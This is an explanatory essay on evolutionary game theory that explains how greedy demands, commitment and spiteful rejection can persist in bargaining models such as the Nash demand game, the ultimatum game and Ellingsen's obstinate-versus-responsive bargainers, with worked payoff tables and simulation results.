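# When evolution favours tough bargaining and spite

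## Bargaining games, commitment and selection

Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations whose members play a game with one another, and in which more successful strategies become more common. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought it into wide use in 1973 with a paper on animal fights. Economists and philosophers have since applied it to human conventions, including those for dividing things. Much of that work is about why people so often split things evenly. But in some of the models, bargainers who insist on a large share, or who accept a loss to make someone else worse off, persist in the population.

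If behaviour spreads because it benefits those who adopt it, it is not obvious how tough bargaining or spite could last. A bargainer who insists on most of the pie will sooner or later meet another who does the same, and then neither gets anything. A bargainer who gives up some of its own gains to punish another loses those gains whatever happens to the other party.

### Two games about a pie

In the Nash demand game, which John Nash introduced in 1950, two players simultaneously demand shares of a pie of size 1. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each player gets what they demanded. If they add up to more, both get nothing. Demands of 0.5 and 0.5 are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing their demand alone. Demands of 0.9 and 0.1 are one too, because a player who asked for more would leave both with nothing, and a player who asked for less would get less.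 As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out, the game has infinitely many equilibria besides the even split.

The rule that both players lose everything is harsh. In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) ask what could have the same effect in ordinary life, where no referee takes the cake away. They answer that the good may spoil while the parties argue, or that the argument may turn into a fight so damaging that the value of the good is negligible by comparison, whoever wins.

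In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the offer or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer next to nothing. However, O'Connor (2019) reports in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* that proposers in experiments make fairly high offers and responders reject low ones, with some variation between cultures. A responder who rejects 0.2 of the total gives up that share to deprive the proposer of the other 0.8, so O'Connor counts rejection as a kind of costly punishment.

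### Gaining by giving up the power to concede

Stubbornness can pay for a reason that has nothing to do with evolution. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) starts from the fact that there is usually a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Anywhere in that range, at least one side would give way rather than lose the bargain, and the other side knows it. The side that gives way is the one that expects the other not to. A bargainer can therefore gain by becoming unable to give way, as long as the other side can see it.

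In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would pay more if pressed. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price the house would cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. The seller must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet is a commitment, which is a restriction on one's own later choices that holds even when keeping to it leaves one worse off.

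Schelling pointed out that the trick fails if the seller doesn't know about the bet, if he can undo it (for instance, by finding the third party and paying a small sum to have the buyer released), or if he has already committed himself to $19,000. Schelling also imagined a country where the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely, so that whoever makes the first firm offer wins. If people there bargain by letter, both may sign before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies players who try to commit but may later turn out to be free to compromise. As both sides' power to commit fades, the outcome approaches the generalised Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a compromise in which each side's share reflects its bargaining power.

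The game of Chicken has the same structure. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives both drivers a payoff of 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel leaves the other a choice between −1 and −10, so the other swerves. But the other driver can reason in the same way, and if both throw out their wheels at once, they crash. Each driver therefore has a motive to commit as early as possible, which Clifton calls a commitment race.

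Schelling's buyer deliberately arranges to be stubborn. But Schelling also remarked that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who truly is. Evolutionary models are largely about people who truly are obstinate, without having chosen to be, and about whether their type prospers.

### What selection by payoff means

Every evolutionary model needs a rule for which types spread, and in these models the rule runs on material payoff: the pie, money or offspring that a player actually ends up with, whatever the player wanted. The most familiar version is the replicator dynamic. Let *p* be the share of the population that uses some strategy, *W* the average payoff to that strategy at the moment, and *A* the average payoff in the whole population. The share then changes at the rate

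*dp/dt* = *p* (*W* − *A*) / *A*

A strategy grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. Since *W* depends on whom the players meet, a strategy can do well in one population and badly in another. Because *p* multiplies everything, a strategy that nobody uses stays at zero, even if it would have done well.

None of this requires genes. Suppose that each player occasionally compares their latest payoff with that of another player chosen at random and, if the other did better, copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this kind of imitation produces the replicator dynamic. "Evolution" in this literature therefore covers imitation and learning as well as inheritance. These processes differ in some respects, though. D'Arms and his co-authors point out that a thoughtful learner whose neighbours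 make very modest demands would ask for more instead of copying them.

An older tool tests only whether a strategy that nearly everyone uses can resist a rare newcomer, without modelling how the population changes. In Maynard Smith's definition, a common strategy S is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every possible newcomer M, either S earns more against S than M does, or the two earn the same against S and S earns more against M than M earns against itself. Payoffs against M matter only when the two strategies earn the same against S, because almost all encounters are with S while M is rare.

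Evolutionary stability and the replicator dynamic can give different results, as they do in the ultimatum game. A responder who rejects low offers earns less than one who accepts everything when an offer is low, and the same otherwise. Game theorists call such a strategy weakly dominated. A weakly dominated strategy can never be evolutionarily stable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the replicator dynamic need not eliminate it. Where every proposer makes generous offers, responders who would reject low ones lose nothing, so their strategy can persist. This partly explains how costly punishment can survive. O'Connor cites several models in which populations do come to make high offers and reject low ones.

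### How greedy demands survive

Large demands can last even when players can't tell what kind of opponent they face. In his 1996 book *Evolution of the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a Nash demand game with only three possible demands, in a very large population that pairs off at random. Each player earns the following.

| Own demand | Opponent demands 1/3 | Opponent demands 1/2 | Opponent demands 2/3 |
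|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone demands 1/2, neither of the other two fixed demands can spread. A rare modest player gets 1/3 while the others get 1/2, and a rare greedy player gets nothing. Of the three fixed demands, only 1/2 is evolutionarily stable.

Suppose instead that half the population demands 1/3 and the other half demands 2/3. A modest player, who demands 1/3, gets it in every encounter. A greedy player gets 2/3 from a modest opponent and nothing from a greedy one, which also averages 1/3, so neither type gains on the other. If greedy players become slightly more common, they meet each other more often and their average falls below 1/3, so their numbers drop back. A newcomer who makes the fair demand of 1/2 succeeds only against the modest half. It earns 1/4 on average, less than either type, and dies out.

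On average, a third of the surplus is wasted. In a quarter of the pairs, two greedy players meet and lose the whole pie, and in another quarter, two modest players meet and leave a third of it unclaimed. More generally, when any greedy demand *x* above one half coexists with the matching modest demand 1 − *x*, the greedy share of the population settles at (2*x* − 1)/*x* and the wasted fraction of the pie is 2*x* − 1. With demands of 0.9 and 0.1, eight players in nine are greedy, four-fifths of the pie is wasted, and everyone averages 0.1.

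Greedy demands survive here because there are modest players to exploit, and modest demands survive because they are safe when half the opponents are greedy. The greedy earn no more than the modest. Schelling's mechanism plays no part, since nobody recognises a greedy player in advance and gives way. Chicken played in a large population settles into a similar balance. With Clifton's payoffs, one driver in ten never swerves and both types average −0.1, although everyone would get 0 if all of them swerved.

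Skyrms simulated populations that started from random mixtures of demands, ranging from zero to ten slices of a ten-slice cake. The even split took over in roughly 62 per cent of runs. Other starting mixtures lead to different outcomes, such as a population in which about a third demand six slices and the rest demand four. The 62 per cent figure depends on treating every starting mixture as equally likely, and nobody knows much about the mixture any real population started from.

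It also depends on random pairing. Skyrms found that if players are somewhat more likely than chance to meet their own type (a correlation of 0.2, where 0 is random and 1 means that types never mix), nearly every starting point leads to the even split. This happens because players who demand 1/2 earn more from meeting their own type than other players do. *Bargaining with neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) similarly found that when players on a grid bargain with those next to them and imitate the successful ones, fair division almost always wins, and quickly.

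D'Arms and colleagues doubted the convenient assumption that players tend to meet their own type. Greedy players have every motive to avoid each other, and modest players have no motive to care whom they meet. When only the players who demand 1/2 could seek out their own type, the mix of greedy and modest became a possible end point again. When greedy players could also avoid each other, with equal skill, the set of starting points leading to that mix grew by about 67 per cent. Reducing the payoffs of both types for being choosy enlarged it by a further 13 per cent or so. Their objection seems right as far as it goes, since the rules of the bargaining game don't determine who meets whom. Dividing the population into groups or social categories is another complication. In the models of this kind that O'Connor (2022) reviews in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, fairness is no longer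 the expected outcome, and discriminatory norms often emerge.

Each of these players makes the same demand of every opponent. Adding a responsive bargainer, who recognises the opponent's strategy and makes the best reply to it, changes the analysis considerably.

### Three things called spite

"Spite" has at least three meanings that are easily confused. A spiteful act harms another and leaves the actor immediately worse off. Rejecting an offer of 0.2 in the ultimatum game is a spiteful act, whatever the responder's motive. Biologists often use the word more narrowly to mean strict spite, which lowers the lifetime reproductive success of both the actor and the victim. If the rejection brings the responder better offers later that more than make up for the lost 0.2, it is a spiteful act but not strict spite. A player has a spiteful preference if they count another's loss as a gain in itself.

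People can act spitefully without ill will, or feel ill will without ever having occasion to act on it. For example, someone may reject low offers purely to build a reputation for toughness. An explanation of one kind of spite therefore need not explain the others. Strict spite seems the hardest to explain, though in a small population an actor who loses a little may still do better than rivals who lose more.

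The last of the three meanings also needs a different kind of model. In Skyrms's model, players have demands but no preferences, and selection acts on the demands directly. In a model of indirect evolution, players have preferences and choose what best satisfies them, while selection acts on the resulting material payoffs. A preference can then spread even if it doesn't match the player's material interest, provided having it changes the outcome.

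Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game values an outcome at his own share minus half of the proposer's. An offer of 0.2 is worth 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 to him, so he rejects it and gets 0. He will accept 1/3, where the two terms cancel. A proposer who cares only about her own share and knows his preference therefore offers him 1/3 and keeps 2/3. He does better in material terms than a responder without the spiteful preference, who would get next to nothing. Since he never has to reject an offer, an observer who recorded only behaviour would see no spiteful act. If the proposer doesn't know his preference, she offers next to nothing, he rejects it, and the preference gains him nothing.

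## Fixed demands against opponents who adapt

In Skyrms's populations, nobody can tell a greedy opponent from a modest one. Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, lets some players tell the difference. His population contains obstinate bargainers, who make the same demand of every opponent, and responsive ones, whom he calls "sophisticated". A responsive bargainer who meets an obstinate one demanding 0.8 asks for 0.2, because asking for more would leave both with nothing.

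A visible commitment therefore pays here as it did for Schelling's house buyer, although nobody in Ellingsen's model decides to make one.

Ellingsen concluded that if the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours obstinate bargainers who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split. If the environment is noisy enough, responsive bargainers survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some of their bargains fail.

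### What each type earns

An obstinate player who demands *d* gets *d* from a responsive opponent, who takes the remaining 1 − *d*. Two obstinate players play the Nash demand game. When two responsive players meet, neither has a fixed demand for the other to adapt to, so the outcome is less obvious. Khan (2018), in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, points out that Ellingsen's responsive players respond only to obstinate opponents. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, build on Ellingsen's model and have two responsive players split the pie equally, as do the examples below.

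With fixed demands of 0.5 and 0.8, the player on the left earns the following.

| Own type | Opponent demands 0.5 | Opponent demands 0.8 | Opponent is responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Demands 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Responsive | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The 0.8 in the right-hand column depends on the responsive player recognising the opponent's type. A responsive player who mistook the greedy opponent for a fair one would ask for 0.5, and both would get nothing. According to Dawid and Dermietzel, Ellingsen appeals to some kind of truthful communication between the players but doesn't describe how it works. They suggest reading the two types as a simplified picture of how firmly negotiators commit themselves in advance. Unions and managements, for example, make public statements before wage talks, and some of these are much harder to back away from than others.

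Whether opponents can recognise toughness also matters in related models. In *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003), tough responders in the ultimatum game die out unless proposers directly observe their commitment. In *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, toughness is a bias that opponents can see.

### Greedy demands among responsive players

If everyone is responsive, all bargains succeed and everyone earns 0.5. A rare newcomer with a fixed demand of 0.8 almost always meets responsive players, who all give way, so it earns 0.8 and its type spreads.

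As it spreads, greedy players meet each other more often and get nothing when they do. Let *R* be the responsive share of the population. Responsive players earn 0.5 from each other and 0.2 from greedy players, while greedy players earn 0.8 from responsive players only. The two types do equally well when

0.5*R* + 0.2(1 − *R*) = 0.8*R*

which gives *R* = 0.4. So 40 per cent of the population is responsive, 60 per cent is greedy, and both types average 0.32. Two greedy players meet in 36 per cent of encounters, and those bargains fail. The greedy players have done well only on the way up. Once the types balance, they earn no more than the players they exploit, and everyone earns less than when the whole population was responsive.

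A fair-minded newcomer who always demands 0.5 can't repair this, because they get 0.5 from the responsive 40 per cent and nothing from the rest, an average of 0.2. But a greedier newcomer who demands 0.9 can enter. They also succeed only against responsive players, and earn 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Any two greedy demands add up to more than the whole, so all greedy players depend on the same responsive opponents, and whoever demands the most from them earns the most. The 0.9 type therefore replaces the 0.8 type, and a type that demands still more can replace the 0.9 type.

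For any fixed demand *d* above one half, the share of responsive players settles at 2(1 − *d*). Every player then earns 2*d*(1 − *d*) on average, and a fraction (2*d* − 1)² of bargains fail.

| Fixed demand | Greedy share | Average payoff | Failed bargains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.48 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.32 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.18 | 64% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, the responsive players have disappeared. They get 0.5 from each other and nothing from opponents who demand everything, while those opponents get 1 from every responsive player they meet. The remaining players all demand the whole pie, so they earn nothing.

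Players who choose their commitments deliberately can also end up demanding the whole surplus. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), two players can each commit to a demand at a cost. If they bargain only once, then in every equilibrium, any player who commits demands the entire surplus. Repeating the game isn't enough to change this, but it can change if the last successful division becomes the status quo, which applies whenever neither player has committed. An agreement today then affects what each player can expect later. If the players are patient and the cost of committing is small, there are equilibria in which they commit to fair demands in almost all periods and waste very little, though the paper doesn't show that players must reach one of these.

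### Why the equal split is the only stable outcome

Ellingsen's model predicts equal division, even though greed can spread easily among responsive players, because the greedy mixtures are not stable either. In each one, some other type can spread.

Ellingsen's result uses neutral stability, a weaker requirement than Maynard Smith's evolutionary stability. In a neutrally stable population, a rare newcomer may do as well as the existing types but can't do better, even counting its encounters with its own kind. According to Dawid and Dermietzel's summary, no population in the model is evolutionarily stable, and the neutrally stable populations are those in which more than half the players always demand 0.5 and the rest are responsive. Every bargain in such a population ends in an equal split.

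The population has to contain players who demand exactly half because they are the only ones who both succeed with each other and refuse to be exploited. As in Skyrms's model, no other fixed demand can spread in a population made up entirely of these players. A responsive newcomer gets 0.5, the same as everyone else, so the population is only neutrally stable.

The requirement that more than half be fair comes from the greediest possible newcomer, who demands the whole pie. This newcomer gets 1 from a responsive player and nothing from a fair one, so its average payoff equals the fraction of players who are responsive. It does worse than the existing players if that fraction is below one half, equally well at exactly one half, and better above it.

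The 40:60 mixture in the example fails Ellingsen's test because players who demand 0.9 can enter. A population in which everyone demands the whole pie fails too. Its members get nothing, while newcomers who demand 0.5 get 0.5 when they meet each other and do no worse otherwise. Responsive players also upset Skyrms's even mixture of demands for 1/3 and 2/3, in which everyone averaged 1/3. A responsive newcomer gets 2/3 from the modest players and 1/3 from the greedy ones, so it averages 1/2 and spreads.

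This argument relies on players being able to demand any amount up to the whole pie. If a law, for example, prevented anyone from demanding more than 0.8, no newcomer could do better than the 0.32 that everyone earns in the 40:60 mixture. A newcomer who demanded more than 0.2 but less than 0.8 would succeed only against responsive players and earn less than the 0.8 type, while one who demanded 0.2 or less would earn at most 0.2. The cap would therefore keep the mixture stable, even though more than a third of all its bargains fail, and the equal split would no longer be the only stable outcome.

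Ellingsen (1995), in the working-paper version of *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, describes bargaining as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. Flexible players almost always get a deal, though it may be a poor one. Committed players are hard to exploit, but they get nothing when they meet an incompatible commitment. When the size of the pie is known, committing to exactly half avoids most of this risk, because two players who both demand half can still agree.

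### How a fair population can break down

The fair population is vulnerable because nothing keeps the responsive share below one half. As long as everyone is either fair or responsive, the two types earn the same, so in a finite population where people copy one another, their proportions change by chance alone.

Occasional newcomers of other types also give responsive players a slight advantage over fair players. A responsive player gets 0.8 against someone who demands 0.2, while a fair player gets only the 0.5 they demanded. Against someone who demands 0.8, a responsive player gets 0.2 and a fair player gets nothing. The advantage of being responsive therefore grows as the population becomes more varied.

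Once enough players are responsive, greedy demands can enter again. A demand of 0.8 earns more than the prevailing 0.5 when more than 62.5 per cent of players are responsive, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A demand of 0.9 needs a share above about 56 per cent. Someone observing the bargains couldn't see this coming, because players divide every pie equally whether 5 or 60 per cent of them are responsive.

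Dawid and Dermietzel simulated this process with 100 agents who bargained in random pairs for 50,000 periods. Each agent could either demand a fixed share of the pie, in tenths from zero to the whole, or be responsive, which made twelve strategies. From time to time, agents revised their strategies by copying others who had earned more. After 1 per cent of these revisions, the computer replaced the agent's strategy with a random one. The simulations differ slightly from the standard Nash demand game, because two compatible demands always divide the whole pie in proportion to what each player asked for, even if the demands add up to less than the whole. Only failed bargains therefore waste any of the pie.

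Without the responsive strategy, almost everyone soon demanded half and kept doing so, however the agents revised their strategies. Adding the responsive strategy made equal division break down repeatedly. In the run that Dawid and Dermietzel describe in most detail, all agents revised their strategies together every 50 periods, and an agent's chance of being copied was proportional to its average payoff. Just before period 20,000, nearly everyone was still fair. Then a substantial number of agents became responsive, partly by chance and partly because a few agents who demanded 0.2 had briefly made being responsive profitable, but the bargains still looked the same. At about period 23,000, random replacement produced a few agents who demanded the whole pie. They spread quickly and drove out both the fair and the responsive agents, after which almost every bargain failed.

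The population returned to equal division only after passing through mixtures of greedy and modest demands that added up to the whole pie. Responsive agents did well in these mixtures, and their return allowed the greediest agents to spread again. Average demands stayed well above one half for almost 10,000 periods, a fifth of the run, before the fair type took over and remained until the end. The number and length of these episodes varied between runs, but Dawid and Dermietzel report that the pattern was robust.

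The episodes depended on a greedy agent arriving when enough of the others were responsive. With 100 agents and a 1 per cent replacement rate, each round of revision brought one random replacement on average, and one in twelve of those demanded everything. Such agents would have appeared about once every 600 periods, and the fair population had resisted dozens of them before one arrived under those conditions.

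Dawid and Dermietzel then varied how the agents learned. Each agent looked at a random group of 5, 30 or 100 agents and copied the most successful. The agents revised either all together or each at random times. The table gives the average distance between the agents' demands and an even half, over 20 runs for each combination, so zero would mean that everyone always demanded half.

| When agents revise | Looking at 5 others | Looking at 30 | Looking at 100 |
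|---|---|---|---|
| Together, every 50 periods | 0.219 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| Together, every 5 periods | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.050 |
| Separately, every 50 periods on average | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.083 |
| Separately, every 5 periods on average | 0.131 | 0.073 | 0.041 |

In most cases, agents who could see more of the population stayed closer to equal division, but they didn't necessarily have fewer breakdowns. Runs in which everyone copied the single best performer had more, because two random replacements could be enough to cause one. If one agent became responsive, another became modest, and the two happened to meet, the responsive agent might earn more than anyone else, so that everyone copied it. The next agent to demand everything would then earn the most and be copied in turn. But these populations also recovered much faster, moving rapidly from one uniform demand to another until they reached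 one half, where they usually stayed for some time.

When all agents revised together every 50 periods, about 41 per cent of bargains failed if agents looked at 5 others, compared with about 8 per cent if they looked at all 100. These rates follow from the average payoffs of 0.297 and 0.46, since every successful bargain gives the two agents an average of 0.5 each.

Carpenter's *Evolutionary Models of Bargaining* (2002) also compared simulations with mathematical predictions. According to Dawid and Dermietzel, its simulations used 1,000 agents and no random replacement, and set each strategy's next share directly from its average payoff. The results were usually very close to the replicator dynamic, and the population needed a minimum proportion of fair players at the start to reach equal division. The two sets of simulations don't really conflict, because Carpenter's design left out most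 of the chance variation that moves a population from a safe mixture of fair and responsive players to a dangerous one.

The length of the breakdowns depends on how often people experiment, whom they copy and how often they reconsider, so it is not a forecast for any real society. Dawid and Dermietzel's results show how much the last two matter. But the simulations do show that a population can pass Ellingsen's stability test and still spend a large part of its history in conflict, because the test covers only one rare newcomer at a time and leaves out slow changes among types that earn the same.

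### When the size of the pie is uncertain

So far, everyone has known how much there was to divide. Suppose instead that the pie is equally likely to be 1.4 or 0.6, so its average size is still 1. Obstinate players demand a fixed amount whatever the size. Responsive players see the size and adapt to it.

Two players who each demand 0.5 now clash half the time, when the pie is only 0.6. When the pie is large, they leave 0.4 unclaimed, so they average only 0.25 each. A responsive newcomer who meets one of them takes 0.9 from the large pie and 0.1 from the small one, an average of 0.5. Being responsive did no harm when the size of the pie was certain, but here responsive players get twice as much as obstinate ones, so they spread.

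No single fixed demand suits both pie sizes. Reducing the demand to 0.3 would prevent the clashes, since two such demands fit within even the small pie. But these players would earn only 0.3, and a responsive newcomer would earn an average of 0.7 against them.

Greedy players then spread after the responsive ones. Responsive players average 0.5 among themselves, but someone who demands 0.6 from them gets it whatever the size of the pie. The average payoffs are as follows.

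| Own type | Opponent demands 0.5 | Opponent demands 0.6 | Opponent is responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Demands 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Responsive | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The 0.6 type and the responsive type balance when each makes up half the population, and both then earn 0.45 on average. Two 0.6 types meet in a quarter of encounters and fail to agree when the pie is small, which is half the time, so one bargain in eight fails. These failures and the unclaimed pie together waste a tenth of the available surplus.

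This mixture is stable, unlike the 40:60 mixture when the pie's size was certain. A player who demands more than 0.6 gets nothing from a small pie, even against a responsive opponent, because the pie isn't big enough. In this population, a demand for 0.8 averages 0.4, and a demand for the whole of the large pie averages 0.35. The possibility of a small pie therefore works much like the legal limit on demands in the earlier example, by stopping demands from escalating until they become self-defeating. Such a population could end up elsewhere, though. Among responsive players alone, a demand for 1.4 would earn 0.7, more than a demand for 0.6 would, so the order in which newcomers arrive could matter.

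Ellingsen found this kind of outcome in sufficiently noisy environments. In his 1995 version, he explains that flexibility attracts greediness. When a population needs flexible members to cope with changing circumstances, greedy players can profit from them.

The example doesn't show how much noise is enough. Two fixed demands of 0.5 clash whenever the pie is even slightly smaller than 1, but Ellingsen's result applies only to sufficiently noisy environments. Khan, summarising the same paper, reports that with some perturbation in the size of the pie, a stable population consists only of fair players. So a little uncertainty may strengthen the fair type in Ellingsen's full model, even though it weakens that type in this simplified one.

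### Selection among rules for responding

Ellingsen's responsive type follows one particular rule, but real bargainers might adapt in many other ways, such as copying what others have demanded or guessing what they will demand next. In Peyton Young's 1993 model, players sample past demands and make the best reply to them, with rare mistakes. Dawid and Dermietzel explain that, in the long run, this population spends most of its time at the Nash bargaining solution, which is an equal split if both sides sample the same number of past bargains. But every player in Young's model follows the same kind of rule, so the model doesn't show which kind selection would favour.

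In Khan's model, the rules for choosing demands compete with one another. Each player bargains with everyone else in every period. A player sometimes chooses a demand by applying a rule to a random sample of the previous period's demands. At other times, the player repeats an earlier demand or copies someone who follows the same rule. Rules whose followers earn more are fitter.

Khan puts only one restriction on the rules, which he calls mild responsiveness. If everyone in the sample demanded the same amount *x*, the player must respond with either *x* or 1 − *x*. A player who expects others to keep demanding *x* will choose 1 − *x*, which is the best reply. A player who imitates others, or who expects them to give way, will choose *x*. The restriction does not apply when the sample contains different demands.

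A mixture of rules can last only if its rules are equally fit, both now and in every situation the population might move into. Khan shows that this can happen only if each player keeps making the same demand. The players still look at samples and apply their rules, but they behave as though born with fixed demands.

He then introduces a player with a new rule. Some newcomer can always do at least as well as the existing population, and only when everyone demands half can no newcomer do better. If everyone demanded 0.4, for example, a newcomer whose rule was to demand 1 − *x* from an opponent demanding *x* would ask for 0.6 and get it every time. If everyone demanded 0.6, nobody would get anything, and the same newcomer would ask for 0.4 and get it. At one half, *x* and 1 − *x* are equal, so every mildly responsive newcomer makes the same demand as everyone else. Khan (2021), in *Evolutionary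 Stability of Behavioural Rules*, later extended the approach to people who play several kinds of game at once.

Khan's result covers a wide range of rules, but not the type that caused the breakdowns in Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations, where a player demands 0.8 whatever the sample contains. Such a player is not mildly responsive, because Khan's restriction requires a player to demand half when everyone in the sample has done so. A fair population in his model therefore never faces a greedy newcomer. His players also respond to the population's past demands and not to their current opponent, so they gain nothing from being known as stubborn. The result is good evidence that equal division can survive many ways of learning from the past, but it doesn't rule out breakdowns when opponents recognise a commitment and give way to it.

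## Toughness as a bias in how bargainers value a deal

Real negotiators are rarely as rigid as Ellingsen's obstinate bargainers. Often they persuade themselves that they don't need the deal very much, and then bargain sensibly given that belief. Suppose a piano is worth $1,000 to a buyer, but he convinces himself while haggling that it is worth only $800. He will still buy it for $700, but if the seller holds out for $900, he will walk away and miss a gain of $100.

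Heifetz and Segev modelled this kind of toughness in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*. Their traders pursue their own interests but misjudge what a deal is worth. Opponents can see how biased a trader is and adjust to it, while selection acts on what each trader actually gains. The model is therefore one of indirect evolution, though the traders do not care about their opponent's payoff.

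### A buyer who undervalues the deal

The effect is easiest to see when only one side is biased. A seller has an item that costs her nothing. The buyer's true value for it, *v*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only he knows it. He acts as if the value were lower by an amount *t*, which the seller can see, perhaps from his manner or past dealings. She names a price, and he accepts or refuses.

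At a price *p*, he buys only if *v* is at least *p* + *t*, which has a probability of 1 − *t* − *p*. The seller's expected revenue is therefore *p*(1 − *t* − *p*), which is highest at *p* = (1 − *t*)/2. Every 0.1 of bias lowers the price by 0.05. The buyer then buys whenever *v* is at least (1 + *t*)/2, and his true expected payoff is

1/2 − (1 + *t*)²/8 − (1 − *t*)²/4

The first two terms together give the average value of what he buys, counting zero when he buys nothing, and the last term is what he pays on average.

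| Bias *t* | Price | Chance of trade | Buyer's true payoff | Seller's payoff | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 45% | 0.146 | 0.203 | 0.349 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 33% | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.156 | 0.063 | 0.219 |
| 2/3 | 0.17 | 17% | 0.125 | 0.028 | 0.153 |

The buyer earns most with a bias of 1/3, a third more than he would earn with no bias. Raising the bias further loses him more in missed deals than it saves him on price. With a bias of 2/3, he pays very little but buys so rarely that he does no better than an unbiased buyer.

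When the bias *t* rises from 0 to 1/3, the seller loses 0.139, much more than the 0.042 the buyer gains. If the item always changed hands, the joint surplus would average 0.5. Even without the bias, a quarter of that is lost because the seller's price is too high for buyers with low values. With a bias of 1/3, 44 per cent is lost.

If buyers with different biases deal with sellers like this one, and the more successful types spread, the population moves towards a bias of 1/3. Unlike Ellingsen's greedy players, these buyers never meet each other, so a tough buyer earns the same however many other buyers are tough. His toughness stays moderate because it loses him deals from the start. It helps him only if the seller notices it. Otherwise she would keep charging 0.5 and he would only miss some good purchases.

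### When both sides can be tough

In Heifetz and Segev's model, both traders have private valuations and can be biased. *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004) analyses a version in which the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller acts as if her cost were higher by ε, and the buyer acts as if his value were lower by τ. Each knows the other's bias but not the other's cost or value.

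The model covers many bargaining mechanisms, from sealed bids to rounds of haggling. Only the probability of a trade and each side's expected gain matter. Let *P* be the probability that two unbiased traders reach a deal, and let *U* and *V* be the average gains of the seller and the buyer, counting zero when they fail to agree.

Biases leave less room for a deal. The seller now acts as if her cost were at least ε, and the buyer as if his value were at most 1 − τ, so they can agree only within a range of length *L* = 1 − ε − τ. Heifetz and Segev assume that the mechanism works within this shorter range just as it did within the full one. The probability of trade becomes *PL*², and the seller's true expected payoff is

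*UL*³ + *PL*²ε

The first term is the gain she believes she is making. The second is a bonus she overlooks while bargaining. Each time she sells, she gives up something worth ε less to her than she thought.

If the buyer is unbiased, a very small ε adds about *P*ε to the second term and subtracts about 3*U*ε from the first. Toughness therefore benefits a trader whose average gain from a completed deal is below 1/3. This average is *U*/*P* for the seller and *V*/*P* for the buyer. The condition excludes mechanisms that permit only very profitable deals, because losing one of those deals outweighs the gain from toughness. For example, if the traders share the gains equally and can trade whenever the value exceeds the cost by some minimum amount, the condition holds if that minimum is below one half.

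For mechanisms that meet the condition, Heifetz, Segev and Talley give the seller's equilibrium bias as

ε = (*P* − 3*U*) / (4*P* − 3*U* − 3*V*)

The buyer's bias has the same formula, with *V* in place of *U* in the numerator. At these biases, neither side would increase its material payoff by becoming tougher or softer. Heifetz and Segev proved that the population converges to these biases from a wide range of starting mixtures, under any process in which types with higher material payoffs spread.

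A sealed-bid auction shows the size of the effect. The seller and the buyer each write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Even unbiased traders shade their bids in this auction, so they trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 0.25. The equilibrium bias is 0.1 on each side, which raises the required gap to 0.4. The chance of trade falls from 28 to 18 per cent, and the average joint gain falls from 0.141 to 0.108.

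The payoff formula gives a trader's average gain with and without a bias of 0.1.

| Own bias | Opponent has no bias | Opponent has a bias of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.070 | 0.051 |
| 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.054 |

The traders face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better with the bias whether or not the opponent is biased, yet two biased traders do worse than two unbiased ones. Against an unbiased opponent, the bias raises a trader's gain by about 5 per cent but cuts the opponent's by about 27 per cent.

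### Why a small bias so often pays

A small bias distorts the buyer's decisions very little, but it can noticeably change what his opponent does. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example has a bias of 0.1 and the price stays at 0.5. He wrongly turns down the item when it is worth between 0.5 and 0.6 to him. He had least to gain from these purchases, so he loses only 0.005 on average by missing them. The lower price that the seller sets in response to the bias is worth about 0.026 to him. With a bias of 0.01, the loss shrinks a hundredfold, to 0.00005, while the benefit shrinks only about tenfold, to 0.0025.

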